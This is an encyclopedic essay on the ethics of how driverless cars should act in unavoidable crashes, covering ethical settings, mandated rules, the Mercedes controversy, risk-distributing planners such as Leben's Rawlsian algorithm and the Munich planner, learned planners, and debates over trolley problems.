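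Suppose that the occupant is safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. A human driver who stayed on course might plead that she only let the pedestrians die. Contissa and colleagues denied this excuse to an occupant with a knob, because she chooses before the crash, which removes the difference between acting and failing to act. But that timing also weakens her defence of necessity, which requires a present danger, and there is none when she turns the knob in her driveway. They replied that she had anticipated the danger. A court would have to decide whether an anticipated danger is enough. If it is not, the knob loses its main legal advantage over a setting that the maker chose.

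Three positions are enough only if the car can predict with certainty who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues proposed a continuous knob. The occupant gives her life a weight w between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets a weight of 1 − w. If swerving would kill the occupant with probability p and staying on course would kill the other person with probability q, the car compares w × p with (1 − w) × q and takes the option with the lower figure. The table shows examples from their paper.

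| Weight on occupant | Risk to occupant if the car swerves | Risk to other person if it stays | Weighted harm: swerve / stay | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 / 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 / 0.28 | stays |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 / 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 / 0.05 | stays |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 / 0.01 | stays |

In the last row, someone dies for certain to spare the occupant a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubted that the law should allow this, but left each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be.

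When more people are involved, the car multiplies each side's weight by the number of people at risk. The owner can therefore use the knob to express attitudes that the three positions cannot capture. Lin, for example, quoted by Stanford CIS in *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, would not want his car to trade his life for one or two others, but thought it plainly wrong for a car to put his life first however many people would die. If a person would accept two deaths to save herself but not three, and all the outcomes are certain, the weight she gives her own life must be between 0.67 and 0.75. Few buyers could say in advance which number they want, and explaining it to a jury would be harder still.

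Lin himself rejected adjustable settings in 2014. According to Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, he called them a "terrible idea" because some people might choose them on racist or otherwise unacceptable grounds. A maker can meet that objection by leaving such options out, as the ethical knob does by distinguishing only between occupants and everyone else. Contissa and colleagues report and accept another of Lin's points, that a maker who builds a knob with an unlawful position is liable along with the occupant who selects it. This point is harder to avoid. The maker therefore has to decide which positions to offer, so the knob does not relieve it of the moral question.

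Bracanović objects on Kantian grounds that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means. This seems mistaken in the tunnel case, because the occupant does not need the child for anything and would survive just as well if the lane were empty. His complaint that such settings are partial is stronger. It rests on the fact that one party to the crash has written the rule in her own favour, and it needs no theory of means and ends.

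### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller opposed personal settings for a different reason, arguing that they are bad even for the people who choose them. Their argument, as Bracanović summarises it, relies on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

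Here is an example, with invented figures, of how this could happen on the road. Each figure is your own risk of dying in a crash, in deaths per million people per year.

| | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises harm | 2 | 4 |
| Your car protects you | 1 | 3 |

Switching your car to self-protection cuts your yearly risk of death from 2 in a million to 1 in a million if the other cars minimise harm, and from 4 to 3 if they protect their occupants. Everyone therefore has a reason to switch, but if everyone does, each person's risk is 3 in a million instead of 2. In a country of 80 million people, that means 240 deaths a year instead of 160. Gogoll and Müller expected even people who started with the unselfish setting to change it once they saw others taking advantage of them.

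Nobody can solve this by acting alone, because a person who is alone in choosing to minimise harm faces the worst risk in the table. Leaving the choice to carmakers would not help much, because they sell to the same people. Contissa and colleagues expected market pressure to push makers towards cars that put the passenger first. Gogoll and Müller therefore wanted governments to mandate a single setting through an industry standard, with the rule "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

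The argument is valid if the numbers fall in that order, but they may not always do so. In Millar's tunnel, one person dies whichever setting the car has, so a mandate changes who dies but not how many. The total falls only if many conflicts are unequal, with several people against one, or a pedestrian against someone with a seat belt and airbags. The table is also based on the assumption that everyone faces the same risks. A person who cycles everywhere gains from the mandate and gives up nothing, while someone who always rides alone in a car and seldom walks might do better if all cars protected their occupants.

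The larger worry is that people would refuse to buy the cars. Surveys suggest that people want others to have harm-minimising cars but would rather ride in one that protects them. Contissa and colleagues warned that a compulsory impartial setting could put people off cars that are much safer than human drivers. Roughly 100 people per million were dying on American roads each year when Lin wrote. Suppose, using the invented figures, that each person's risk depends only on the kind of car they use, and that the mandate persuades 1 person in 100 to keep driving an ordinary car. The average risk is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3 per million, which cancels the mandate's whole advantage.

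Bracanović rejects the mandate on principle as well. He objects that the state would be choosing whom to sacrifice and taking a moral decision away from people when they most need to make it themselves. He does not think a referendum would help, since the majority can be wrong about killing. He also argues that utilitarians should hesitate, because people who know that an institution may sacrifice them live in fear of it. Many utilitarians oppose killing one healthy patient to save five for the same reason. The comparison is strained, because traffic already kills people unpredictably, and a rule that lowers everyone's risk gives them less to fear.

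Bracanović would give cars no ethics settings, by which he means no rules for choosing one human life over another. This avoids ranking people, but the car still has to do something at the tunnel. If it brakes hard and stays in its lane, the child dies. Braking and staying in the lane is also a rule that someone chose, and the child's parents could reasonably ask why they chose it.

### A choice within limits

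Nyholm suggests a middle way in which the law sets limits for every car, but people who sincerely wish to be more altruistic than the law requires can choose to be. He adds that some choice might make it easier to hold people responsible for what their cars do. In *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, Formosa (2022) reaches a similar view from research on choice architecture, the study of how the presentation of options affects what people pick. He favours default settings required by law, with limited control for users.

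Letting people change the default setting only to make it more altruistic fits the arguments so far better than either extreme. It is consistent with the part of Millar's analogy that still holds, since an occupant can consent to risk her own life but not the child's. It also avoids the prisoner's dilemma, because someone who picks a more altruistic setting lowers other people's risk and raises her own, so nobody has to match her to stay safe.

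But a limited choice may give occupants little control. Most people leave defaults alone, so whoever sets the default will decide what happens in nearly every crash. An occupant who never opened the menu has not given informed consent in Millar's sense. An occupant may also be choosing for others. If a mother sets the car to hit the wall, she makes that choice for her daughter in the back seat, who has consented no more than the child in the road. In a driverless taxi, the person at risk may have been in the car for only five minutes, and a commenter on Practical Ethics pointed out in 2014 that the taxi company, not the passengers, might make the decision.

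### When the behaviour is learned

People often avoid the question of who decides by saying that the software does. Millar himself described the tunnel car as deciding not to swerve, though he treated robots as moral actors only for the practical purpose of evaluating their design. When a car's planner scores paths, such a decision is easy to restate in terms of the penalties that engineers chose.

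A trained network may contain no such penalties. Suppose developers train a network on recordings of human driving. A training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its steering and braking resemble the drivers'. The recordings may include no child at a tunnel mouth. If the car meets one, the network's numbers determine its response, and nobody has chosen whether the child dies. The car might brake hard because most of the recorded drivers braked in emergencies, or swerve because some of them went round obstacles.

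When a trained network drives the car, "the software decided" means that the manoeuvre followed from the network's training and the car's sensor readings. Nobody picked the outcome, and the phrase does not imply that the software weighed the child's life against the occupant's. The developers still chose how to train and test the network, and the company chose to put the car on the road. They could stage the tunnel problem in a simulator. If the simulated car hits the child and they release it anyway, they have accepted that result. Not running the test is also a decision, because it leaves a foreseeable outcome to chance.

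Learned behaviour also makes it harder to give the choice to anyone but the maker. With a scoring planner, engineers could in principle connect an ethical knob to the penalties. With a trained network, they would have to train the network to respond to the knob or add a separate system to override it, and then show that the result works in crashes too rare to supply much data. A legislator who prescribed a setting would have the same trouble checking that cars followed it. For now, the maker decides unless someone finds a way to build the occupant's or the legislator's choice into the car.

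### What Mercedes said in Paris

Millar argues that letting makers decide is paternalistic, and *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) objects to it on grounds of fairness.

 

That paper defends a principle that forbids firms to program their cars to systematically favor their own occupants over people in other vehicles, whatever buyers would prefer. One carmaker had already learned how the public might react to a company that seemed to do this.

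Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, discussed the company's future driverless cars in an interview at the Paris Motor Show in autumn 2016. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, reported on 5 October that the cars would put their occupants first. "Save the one in the car," von Hugo said, if one death is all you are sure you can prevent. He argued that crashes are complicated, so a car that sacrificed its occupant to save people outside could not know what would happen to them afterwards. He also expected such dilemmas to matter less than people thought, and said that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing them.

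Von Hugo bases his argument on whom the car can be sure of saving, which does not always favour the occupant. If a car can steer into a barrier at a speed that a belted adult will almost certainly survive, hitting the barrier to avoid the pedestrian may be the surest way to prevent a death. His reasoning would then support the opposite of his rule.

Few of the reports dwelt on that. The Register (2016) wrote that Mercedes had put people in cars first and the "squishy non-car-driving masses" last. Jalopnik's *Mercedes Decides Who An Autonomous Car Should Save* asked whether a rich old man's Mercedes would run over a bunch of children. But Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, found von Hugo's reasoning broadly compelling.

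Within about two weeks the company disowned the remarks. It told Jalopnik that the magazine Car and Driver, which had published much the same quotations, had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the statement from Daimler, the parent company. Daimler denied that it had ever decided in favour of occupants. It said that no programmer or automated system has the right to judge the worth of each person's life, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another. It promised to follow the law and whatever society came to accept.

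Jalopnik thought Mercedes had no good option, because promising to save pedestrians would have meant telling buyers that their own car might kill them. Nyholm suggests that those who were outraged did not picture themselves as Mercedes buyers. They could then want Mercedes owners to have harm-minimising cars without wanting one themselves. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the surveys.

In its correction, Daimler left the question to lawmakers, and Germany's 2017 rules later settled part of it. Daimler did not specify there what a Mercedes would do at Millar's tunnel. If nobody may choose between the child and the occupant, the obvious course is for the car to brake in its lane rather than swerve into the wall. The child would then die, as under the rule Daimler had disowned.

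## Choosing whom to endanger: from the helmet example to software that distributes risk

Whether the maker, the occupant or a legislature picks the rule, an engineer has to write it in a form that a computer can apply in a fraction of a second, using uncertain measurements. Noah Goodall, a research scientist at a transport research centre in Virginia, addressed this task in two 2014 publications. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) wrote that he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. A literature review cited in *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) dates the first research publication on such decisions to 2014.

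### Why even perfect cars crash

In two publications, including the book chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall responded to critics who expected better sensors and software to prevent every crash, leaving nothing to decide. He asked readers to imagine a car that has complete information about its surroundings and reacts instantly. It is waiting at a red light, surrounded by other vehicles, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car has no room to avoid the crash, though it may be able to soften the impact.

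Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, and a robot can check its planned path to avoid such states. But the researchers who developed the idea concede that no car can be sure of avoiding them among drivers, pedestrians and animals that move unpredictably. It can only avoid situations that look risky according to a model of how others usually behave.

The car cannot rely on a person to take over either. At 100 km/h, US road-design guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to notice an unusual situation and react. Many crashes develop faster, so the computer will usually still be in control.

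Goodall reworked Marcus's school bus example to show what the software has to handle. An oncoming bus drifts into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car will certainly have a severe crash if it veers off the bridge, and a moderate one if it hits the bus head-on. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus driver steers back in time. If the driver doesn't, the two vehicles hit each other off-centre, which is more dangerous than a full frontal collision.

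To compare such options, Goodall multiplied the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and added up the results. For a manoeuvre X with possible outcomes x:

expected harm of X = sum over all x of P(x given X) × s(x)

Suppose a severe crash scores 10 and a moderate one scores 4. Leaving the bridge then scores 10 and meeting the bus head-on scores 4. Squeezing past scores 10 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that the bus steers back, so it is the best option only if q is above 60%. Goodall thought the bus was unlikely to steer back once it had drifted so far, in which case the car should take the head-on crash. He regarded the probabilities as the hardest part technically and the severity function s as the hardest part morally, because it has to put deaths, injuries and damaged property on a single scale.

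### The helmet example

A car that minimises expected harm will hit the cheaper of two vehicles if it measures harm in money. If it measures harm by injury, it will hit the car with the better safety rating, and a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet, and the helmet reduces her chance of dying if hit from 30% to 20% (the figures are invented). If cars chose at random, the rider with the helmet would have a 10% chance of dying in such a crash and the rider without one a 15% chance. A car that minimises expected harm always hits the rider with the helmet, so her chance rises to 20% and the other rider's falls to zero. This reduces expected deaths per crash from 0.25 to 0.20, but she bears all of the remaining risk, and only because she protected herself. Goodall thought many people would consider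 this unfair, and that learning a computer had made the choice would not console them.

A rule of hitting the rider who wears a helmet would hardly ever make it sensible to ride without one. Even if wearing a helmet always made a rider the target and going without one always spared her, she would gain by taking it off only if these forced choices between riders were more than half as common as all her other crashes. The objection to the rule is therefore mainly about fairness rather than incentives.

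The same reasoning extends to traits people cannot change. Goodall cited crash statistics showing that when two similar cars collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of about the same age, and a driver aged 70 is three times as likely to die as one aged 20. A car that could estimate age and sex from faces would therefore steer towards young men. Germany's rules later prohibited weighing such personal features.

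### Road space

In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) moved the helmet example from crashes to ordinary driving. A car programmed to value all lives equally should leave more room when it passes a rider without a helmet, who is less likely to survive a collision. A rider with a helmet then gets less room every time a driverless car passes.

Google had patented something similar in 2014. In the patent's example, a car in the middle of three lanes has a large truck on its right and a small car on its left, and it moves slightly towards the small car. Many drivers do this without thinking. Goodall worried that if every driverless car did it, people in small cars would face extra danger simply because their cars are small.

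He also described how a company could be unfair without intending to be. Suppose its software decides how far cars stay from pedestrians in each district based on how much injured people there have received in legal settlements. If people in poor districts settled for less because they were poor, the cars would pass closer to them. Few cars will ever have to choose between two motorcyclists, but the small differences in risk in these cases add up over millions of journeys, even though the car isn't choosing a victim and usually nobody gets hurt. In another paper that year, Goodall argued for replacing trolley problems with risk management.

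### Goodall's three phases

Goodall did not think harm minimisation or a list of rules would be enough. Computers follow rules literally, so a car that obeyed Asimov's ban on harming people could not brake hard, because that might give its occupants whiplash. A car trained on human behaviour would learn to do what people do instead of what they think is right, and a driver might push the next car into oncoming traffic to save himself. A maker could also hide a preference for its own customers inside a neural network, where outsiders would notice it only after years of crash statistics. Goodall therefore proposed developing ethical cars in three phases, each to begin when the technology allowed.

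1. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and carmakers agree on public rules, for example that injury is better than death, that property damage is better than injury, and that vulnerable road users should get the most protection. A safety score settles cases that the rules leave open. If the rules conflict or do not apply, the car brakes and takes evasive action.
2. A neural network learns from recorded and simulated crashes that people have scored at leisure for how ethical each response was. The rules from the first phase remain as limits on what it may do.
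3. Software translates the network's decisions into explanations in ordinary language, so that people can find and correct its mistakes.

The rule about vulnerable road users brings back the helmet problem if engineers apply it to individuals, because a rider without a helmet is more vulnerable than one with a helmet. They can avoid this by treating all motorcyclists as equally vulnerable. The fallback is not entirely neutral either, since evasive action may send the car towards somebody else. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default rather than swerve.

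### Three ways to divide the same danger

Expected harm can also be calculated for each person separately, by multiplying the probability that the person is in a collision by the harm it would do to them. If 1 is the greatest possible harm, a cyclist with a 20% chance of a collision that would do 0.5 of harm faces a risk of 0.10. The table gives invented risks for three people under three manoeuvres.

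| Manoeuvre | Occupant | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest risk | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 |

A car that minimises total risk picks A, which exposes the cyclist to ten times as much risk as anyone else. A car that minimises the highest individual risk picks B, which lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.04 but raises the total by 0.03. A car that equalises risk picks C, even though all three people would be safer under B. Equalising risk therefore makes sense only alongside a rule that reduces danger.

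None of these rules protects the motorcyclist with the helmet. She faces a risk of 0.20 if the car hits her, and the other rider faces a risk of 0.30 if it hits them instead. In each case, the rider who isn't hit faces no risk. Hitting her therefore gives the lower total risk, the lower maximum and the smaller gap between the riders. To spare her, designers have to leave the helmet out of the calculation or give less weight to risks that people bring on themselves.

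### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, defended the rule that picks B. He drew on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society's rules are fair if self-interested people would accept them without knowing their own position in it. Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off, a principle known as maximin. Leben's algorithm applies maximin to the car's estimates of each person's chance of survival.

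The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival, while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. The lowest chance of survival is 5% for braking and 1% for swerving, so the car brakes. Leben himself added two steps for ties. When two manoeuvres have the same lowest figure, the algorithm removes that figure from both and compares the next lowest. If all the figures match, it picks at random.

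On these figures, braking kills 3.81 people on average and swerving kills 1.03. If the passenger had the 5% chance and the pedestrians the 1% chance, the car would swerve. The difference between about four deaths and one therefore depends on four percentage points in a survival estimate, and it is hard to believe any car could estimate survival that precisely.

Leben replied that every rule produces some strange results if people apply it consistently, and that this one seems less strange to someone who does not know which of the five people they will be. But if you are equally likely to be any of the five, your chance of survival is 24% if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves, so a self-interested person would choose to swerve. Leben can avoid this conclusion only by adopting Rawls's stricter version of the thought experiment, in which people do not even know how likely they are to end up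 in each position. That may suit people choosing the basic rules of a society, but it is strange to ignore the probabilities when the car has just counted the people. Geoff Keeling also rejected Leben's answer, in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

Leben also considered the worry that his algorithm rewards people for being fragile, since the passenger survives here because the wall is slightly deadlier than the car. As with helmets, the incentive is weak because such dilemmas are rare, and a person who gives up a seat belt to benefit from them is in more danger in every other crash.

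### A planner that combines the principles

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich combined these rules in software that plans a car's path. According to a press release on Presseportal, Franziska Poszler, the team's ethicist, thought that relying on traditional ethical theories alone had led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp 2022), published in a journal in 2023, instead treated the problem as one of distributing risk. Leben was later an examiner of Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

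Like other planners that score candidate paths, it picks the one with the best score, but it first estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses only from the best level available, so the car takes a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if there is nothing better. The score normally covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no path is fully valid, it covers only risk.

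To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where other road users will go. To estimate harm, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a formula to US crash records, using the chance of a serious injury as the measure. The formula depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

change in A's speed = (B's mass ÷ combined mass) × speed at which A and B meet

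If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist at 50 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3 km/h. The formula also includes the part of the vehicle that is hit, and it has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics. It also leaves out helmet use, so the planner would treat Goodall's two motorcyclists alike.

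The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum of four terms.

- Average risk, which favours the least total danger.
- The average gap between two people's risks, which favours equality.
- The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues call this maximin too, but Leben's version takes probability into account and theirs does not.
- A deduction for responsibility, which reduces the weight of the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

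The average risk and average gap add up to 0.10 for A and 0.07 for both B and C. With equal weights, B and C therefore score the same on these two terms, although C is worse for everyone. Minimising the sum can even mean endangering somebody for no benefit. If the pedestrian's risk in B rises from 0.03 to 0.06, nobody is safer, but the sum falls from 0.07 to 0.06 because all three people now face the same risk. Designers can prevent this by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues left the choice of weights to public debate, but they used equal weights in their own tests.

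The deduction for responsibility is meant to discourage people from stepping out because they know the car will stop, as Lin's teenagers did. Suppose the cyclist has run a red light and the planner counts only half of her risk. The total for A then falls from 0.12 to 0.07, which makes the car more likely to put her in danger. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry some responsibility because of the mass they bring onto the road, and a driver who runs into the car ahead carries more. Geisslinger and colleagues admitted that software could not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. They never let the deduction reach 100%, so the safety of a person at fault always counts for something.

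They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They tested each in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less risk than the selfish one did, and the car's own risk was about the same.

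In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in their risk estimates. The ethical planner's clear advantage therefore appears only in the risks that the planner itself calculates. The tests also left out the responsibility term, because the other road users in the simulation never reacted to the car.

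### Overtaking a cyclist

The maximum acceptable risk matters most in ordinary driving. Geisslinger and colleagues use the example of a car behind cyclists. If overtaking would exceed the limit, the car stays behind them, no matter how much time it loses. The researchers did not propose a figure for the limit.

One way to set an acceptable risk is to compare the value of time with the value of safety. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values of $9.1 million for preventing one death and $26.44 for an hour of personal travel time. Saving one passenger a minute is then worth about 44 cents, which would justify about a 1 in 21 million risk of killing someone. This simple calculation does not explain why the cyclist should bear a risk so that the passenger can save a minute.

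For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 experts about a similar case. The car is behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, its passenger has an important meeting, and the opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about obeying the line. Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to propose principles for such decisions, but did not build a planner.

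### Risk from the other driver's side

A driverless car calculates risk using its own planned movements, which the people around it do not know. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner overlooks this difference. If a car comes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front, its calculations may show little danger even though the other driver is taken by surprise. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That seems wrong, since its harm formula gives very different results for the cyclist and the car, but their point about surprise is sound.

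Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a planner with three settings in 683 simulated scenarios. It could minimise risk from the car's point of view, from the other road users' point of view, or as an average of the two. Compared with the first setting, averaging raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the other road users' point of view gave the worst overall result, because it put so much danger on the car.

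In a merging test, the planner also took a narrow gap when other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, and waited for a larger one when they did not. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of what drivers expect are still at an early stage. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and 547 of the 683 scenarios were at T-junctions.

### Planners that learn

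All these planners follow formulas that people wrote. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to train such behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Li and Okhrin released one such program, EthicAR, with their paper *Learning to Drive Ethically* in August 2025.

EthicAR chooses a target speed, a position across the road and the time in which to reach them, and ordinary control software does the steering and braking. It earns 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so it loses no more points for hitting a pedestrian than for leaving the road. Most of the ethical considerations are in a separate cost, which uses the first three terms of the Munich formula. The program was trained to maximize its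 points while keeping this cost below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin made the program revisit its most instructive experiences more often.

They trained EthicAR in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and tested it on 75 new ones. The table compares EthicAR's average risks under the strictest cost limit with those of a program trained on driving rewards alone.

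| What training took into account | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rewards only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Rewards and the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Rewards and everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement for other people came from making the car protect itself, since a car that avoids collisions also avoids hitting people. Taking everyone's risk into account reduced their risk further, from 0.099 to 0.071, but results varied so much between scenarios that this difference may not be reliable. Li and Okhrin concluded that considering others also makes the car safer. That held under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest one the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, 0.025 against 0.031.

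In one test, the program trained on driving rewards alone tried to squeeze past a cyclist despite heavy oncoming traffic, while EthicAR stayed behind. But the simulator gave EthicAR everyone's exact position, which real sensors cannot do, and Li and Okhrin measured its success with the same risk formula they had used to train it.

### Learning from human judgments

EthicAR learned to satisfy a formula. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried to teach a program moral judgments from people, much as Goodall had proposed for his second phase. In each of their 200 scenarios, braking cannot prevent a collision, and the program must stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right. It receives each scenario as 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

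Two people from a college population, with no training in ethical theory, looked at pairs of responses and said which was more ethical. A second program, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. Under this model, the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores, so a response that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. The main program then learned to choose responses with high scores. These scores made up 70% of its reward, and fixed safety rules the other 30%.

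Mbrice and colleagues compared the program's choices with a written code that always minimises pedestrian casualties. The program agreed with the code in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the human judgments and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They report that in about half the scenarios the program departed from the code by sacrificing the car's occupants, and they believe it learned this from the raters. In their view, it had learned the ethics people practise rather than a philosophical definition of ethics. Leben had similarly warned in *Ethics for Robots* (2019) that machines trained on human judgments will also learn human biases.

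The evidence for this reading is weak. The program never swerved left, although that was the correct answer under the code in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction does not explain why it swerved right but never left, unless the scenarios put the sacrifice on the right. A badly trained reward model would explain it, and Mbrice and colleagues report that the model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. With only two raters, nobody can tell a widespread moral view from a personal quirk. The 90.3% also cannot be a score on the same test, because 36 correct answers out of 40 would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%.

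Mbrice and colleagues also trained a version they describe as Kantian, but its code gives the same answer in every scenario, which is to stay in the lane. The program could learn that without taking anyone on the road into account, and they used the result only to check that their training software worked.

There is no public evidence that any of these planners runs in a commercial car. The published results for EthicAR, the Munich planner and the planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues all come from simulations. The Ethical Decision Head has not driven even a simulated car, because each of its scenarios ends after one choice. Google's patents show that the company considered how to divide risk between a truck and a small car, but not that its cars ever moved over to do so.

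## Does a driverless car face a trolley problem?

The planners that distribute risk work with probabilities, which the trolley cases leave out. From 2016, several philosophers and engineers argued that omissions like this make the trolley problem a poor guide to driverless cars. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sorted the objections into four arguments and rejected them all. He defines a trolley case as one in which the car has two options, knows what each will lead to, and cannot satisfy the interests of everyone affected.

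Some people treat trolley cases as predictions of what driverless cars will encounter on the road, and others treat them as instructions for the cars' software. Philosophers mostly use them to test moral principles. An objection can defeat one of these uses without affecting the others.

### Responsibility and fault

In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids published one of the first papers critical of the comparison between driverless car accidents and the trolley problem. Nyholm later recalled that they wrote it because people were often making the comparison too loosely. In one of their examples, a car with five passengers meets a heavy truck that has suddenly left its lane. The car can save the five only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill a pedestrian.

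Nyholm and Smids thought that trolley cases leave out much of what matters when a driverless car can't avoid a crash, including who is responsible for it, even though the car's choice resembles the bystander's at the switch. When students ask whether someone who pushes a man off a bridge would go to prison, philosophy teachers usually tell them to set the question aside, but nobody can set aside legal responsibility after a real crash. When one of Google's cars hit a bus in 2016, the company accepted part of the responsibility and promised to improve how its software predicts what buses will do.

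The people in a trolley case are also equally innocent. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both pointed out in 2020 that this is often untrue in traffic. If a reckless driver creates the danger, it seems fair for that driver to bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution. The Munich planner's deduction for responsibility follows the same idea. Kamm also thought that philosophers can learn little about the trolley problem from many car dilemmas, because these dilemmas do not isolate the distinctions it is about.

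John Basl and Jeff Behrends reply in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that a thought experiment can include any detail its author chooses. The bystander could face a lawsuit, for example, or the switch could have only an 80% chance of working. Throwing that switch leads to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 deaths on average, compared with five if she does nothing. This answers the objection to thought experiments as a method, but it does not make the existing literature more useful. Philosophers cannot use a verdict on Foot's tram driver to work out how much extra risk a careless motorist should bear, so they need new cases.

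Nyholm reports that Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White found suggestions in Foot's and Thomson's early papers for separating people who are involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not. In the truck example, the five passengers are taking part in motor traffic and the pedestrian is not, so he can complain that the car moved their danger onto him, even though they outnumber him.

Nassim JafariNaimi made a harsher criticism, arguing that the comparison forces ethics into a utilitarian frame in which only the number of lives saved matters. That is fair to some of the dilemmas people have written for cars. But in the same early papers, Foot and Thomson designed their cases to show that numbers do not settle the matter, since the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

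Nyholm has since softened his view. He now thinks the comparison is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes, and he recommends it as one method among several. This reason gives the comparison only modest support, since carefully listing the ways any comparison fails would be useful for the same reason.

### Risks and certain outcomes

Goodall argued in 2016 that engineers should treat the ethics of driving as risk management. In his example, a car calculates a 90% chance that it has detected a pedestrian, a 70% chance that a pedestrian there would run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The chance that a pedestrian will run into the road is therefore 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, while the chance that another vehicle is blocking a lane change is 2%. The car should probably change lanes, but neither outcome is certain.

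Goodall wanted to keep trolley cases, which he thought were good for checking whether a strategy does something outrageous in a rare situation. He worried that people who found the trolley problem unrealistic would also dismiss the rest of the ethics of driverless cars.

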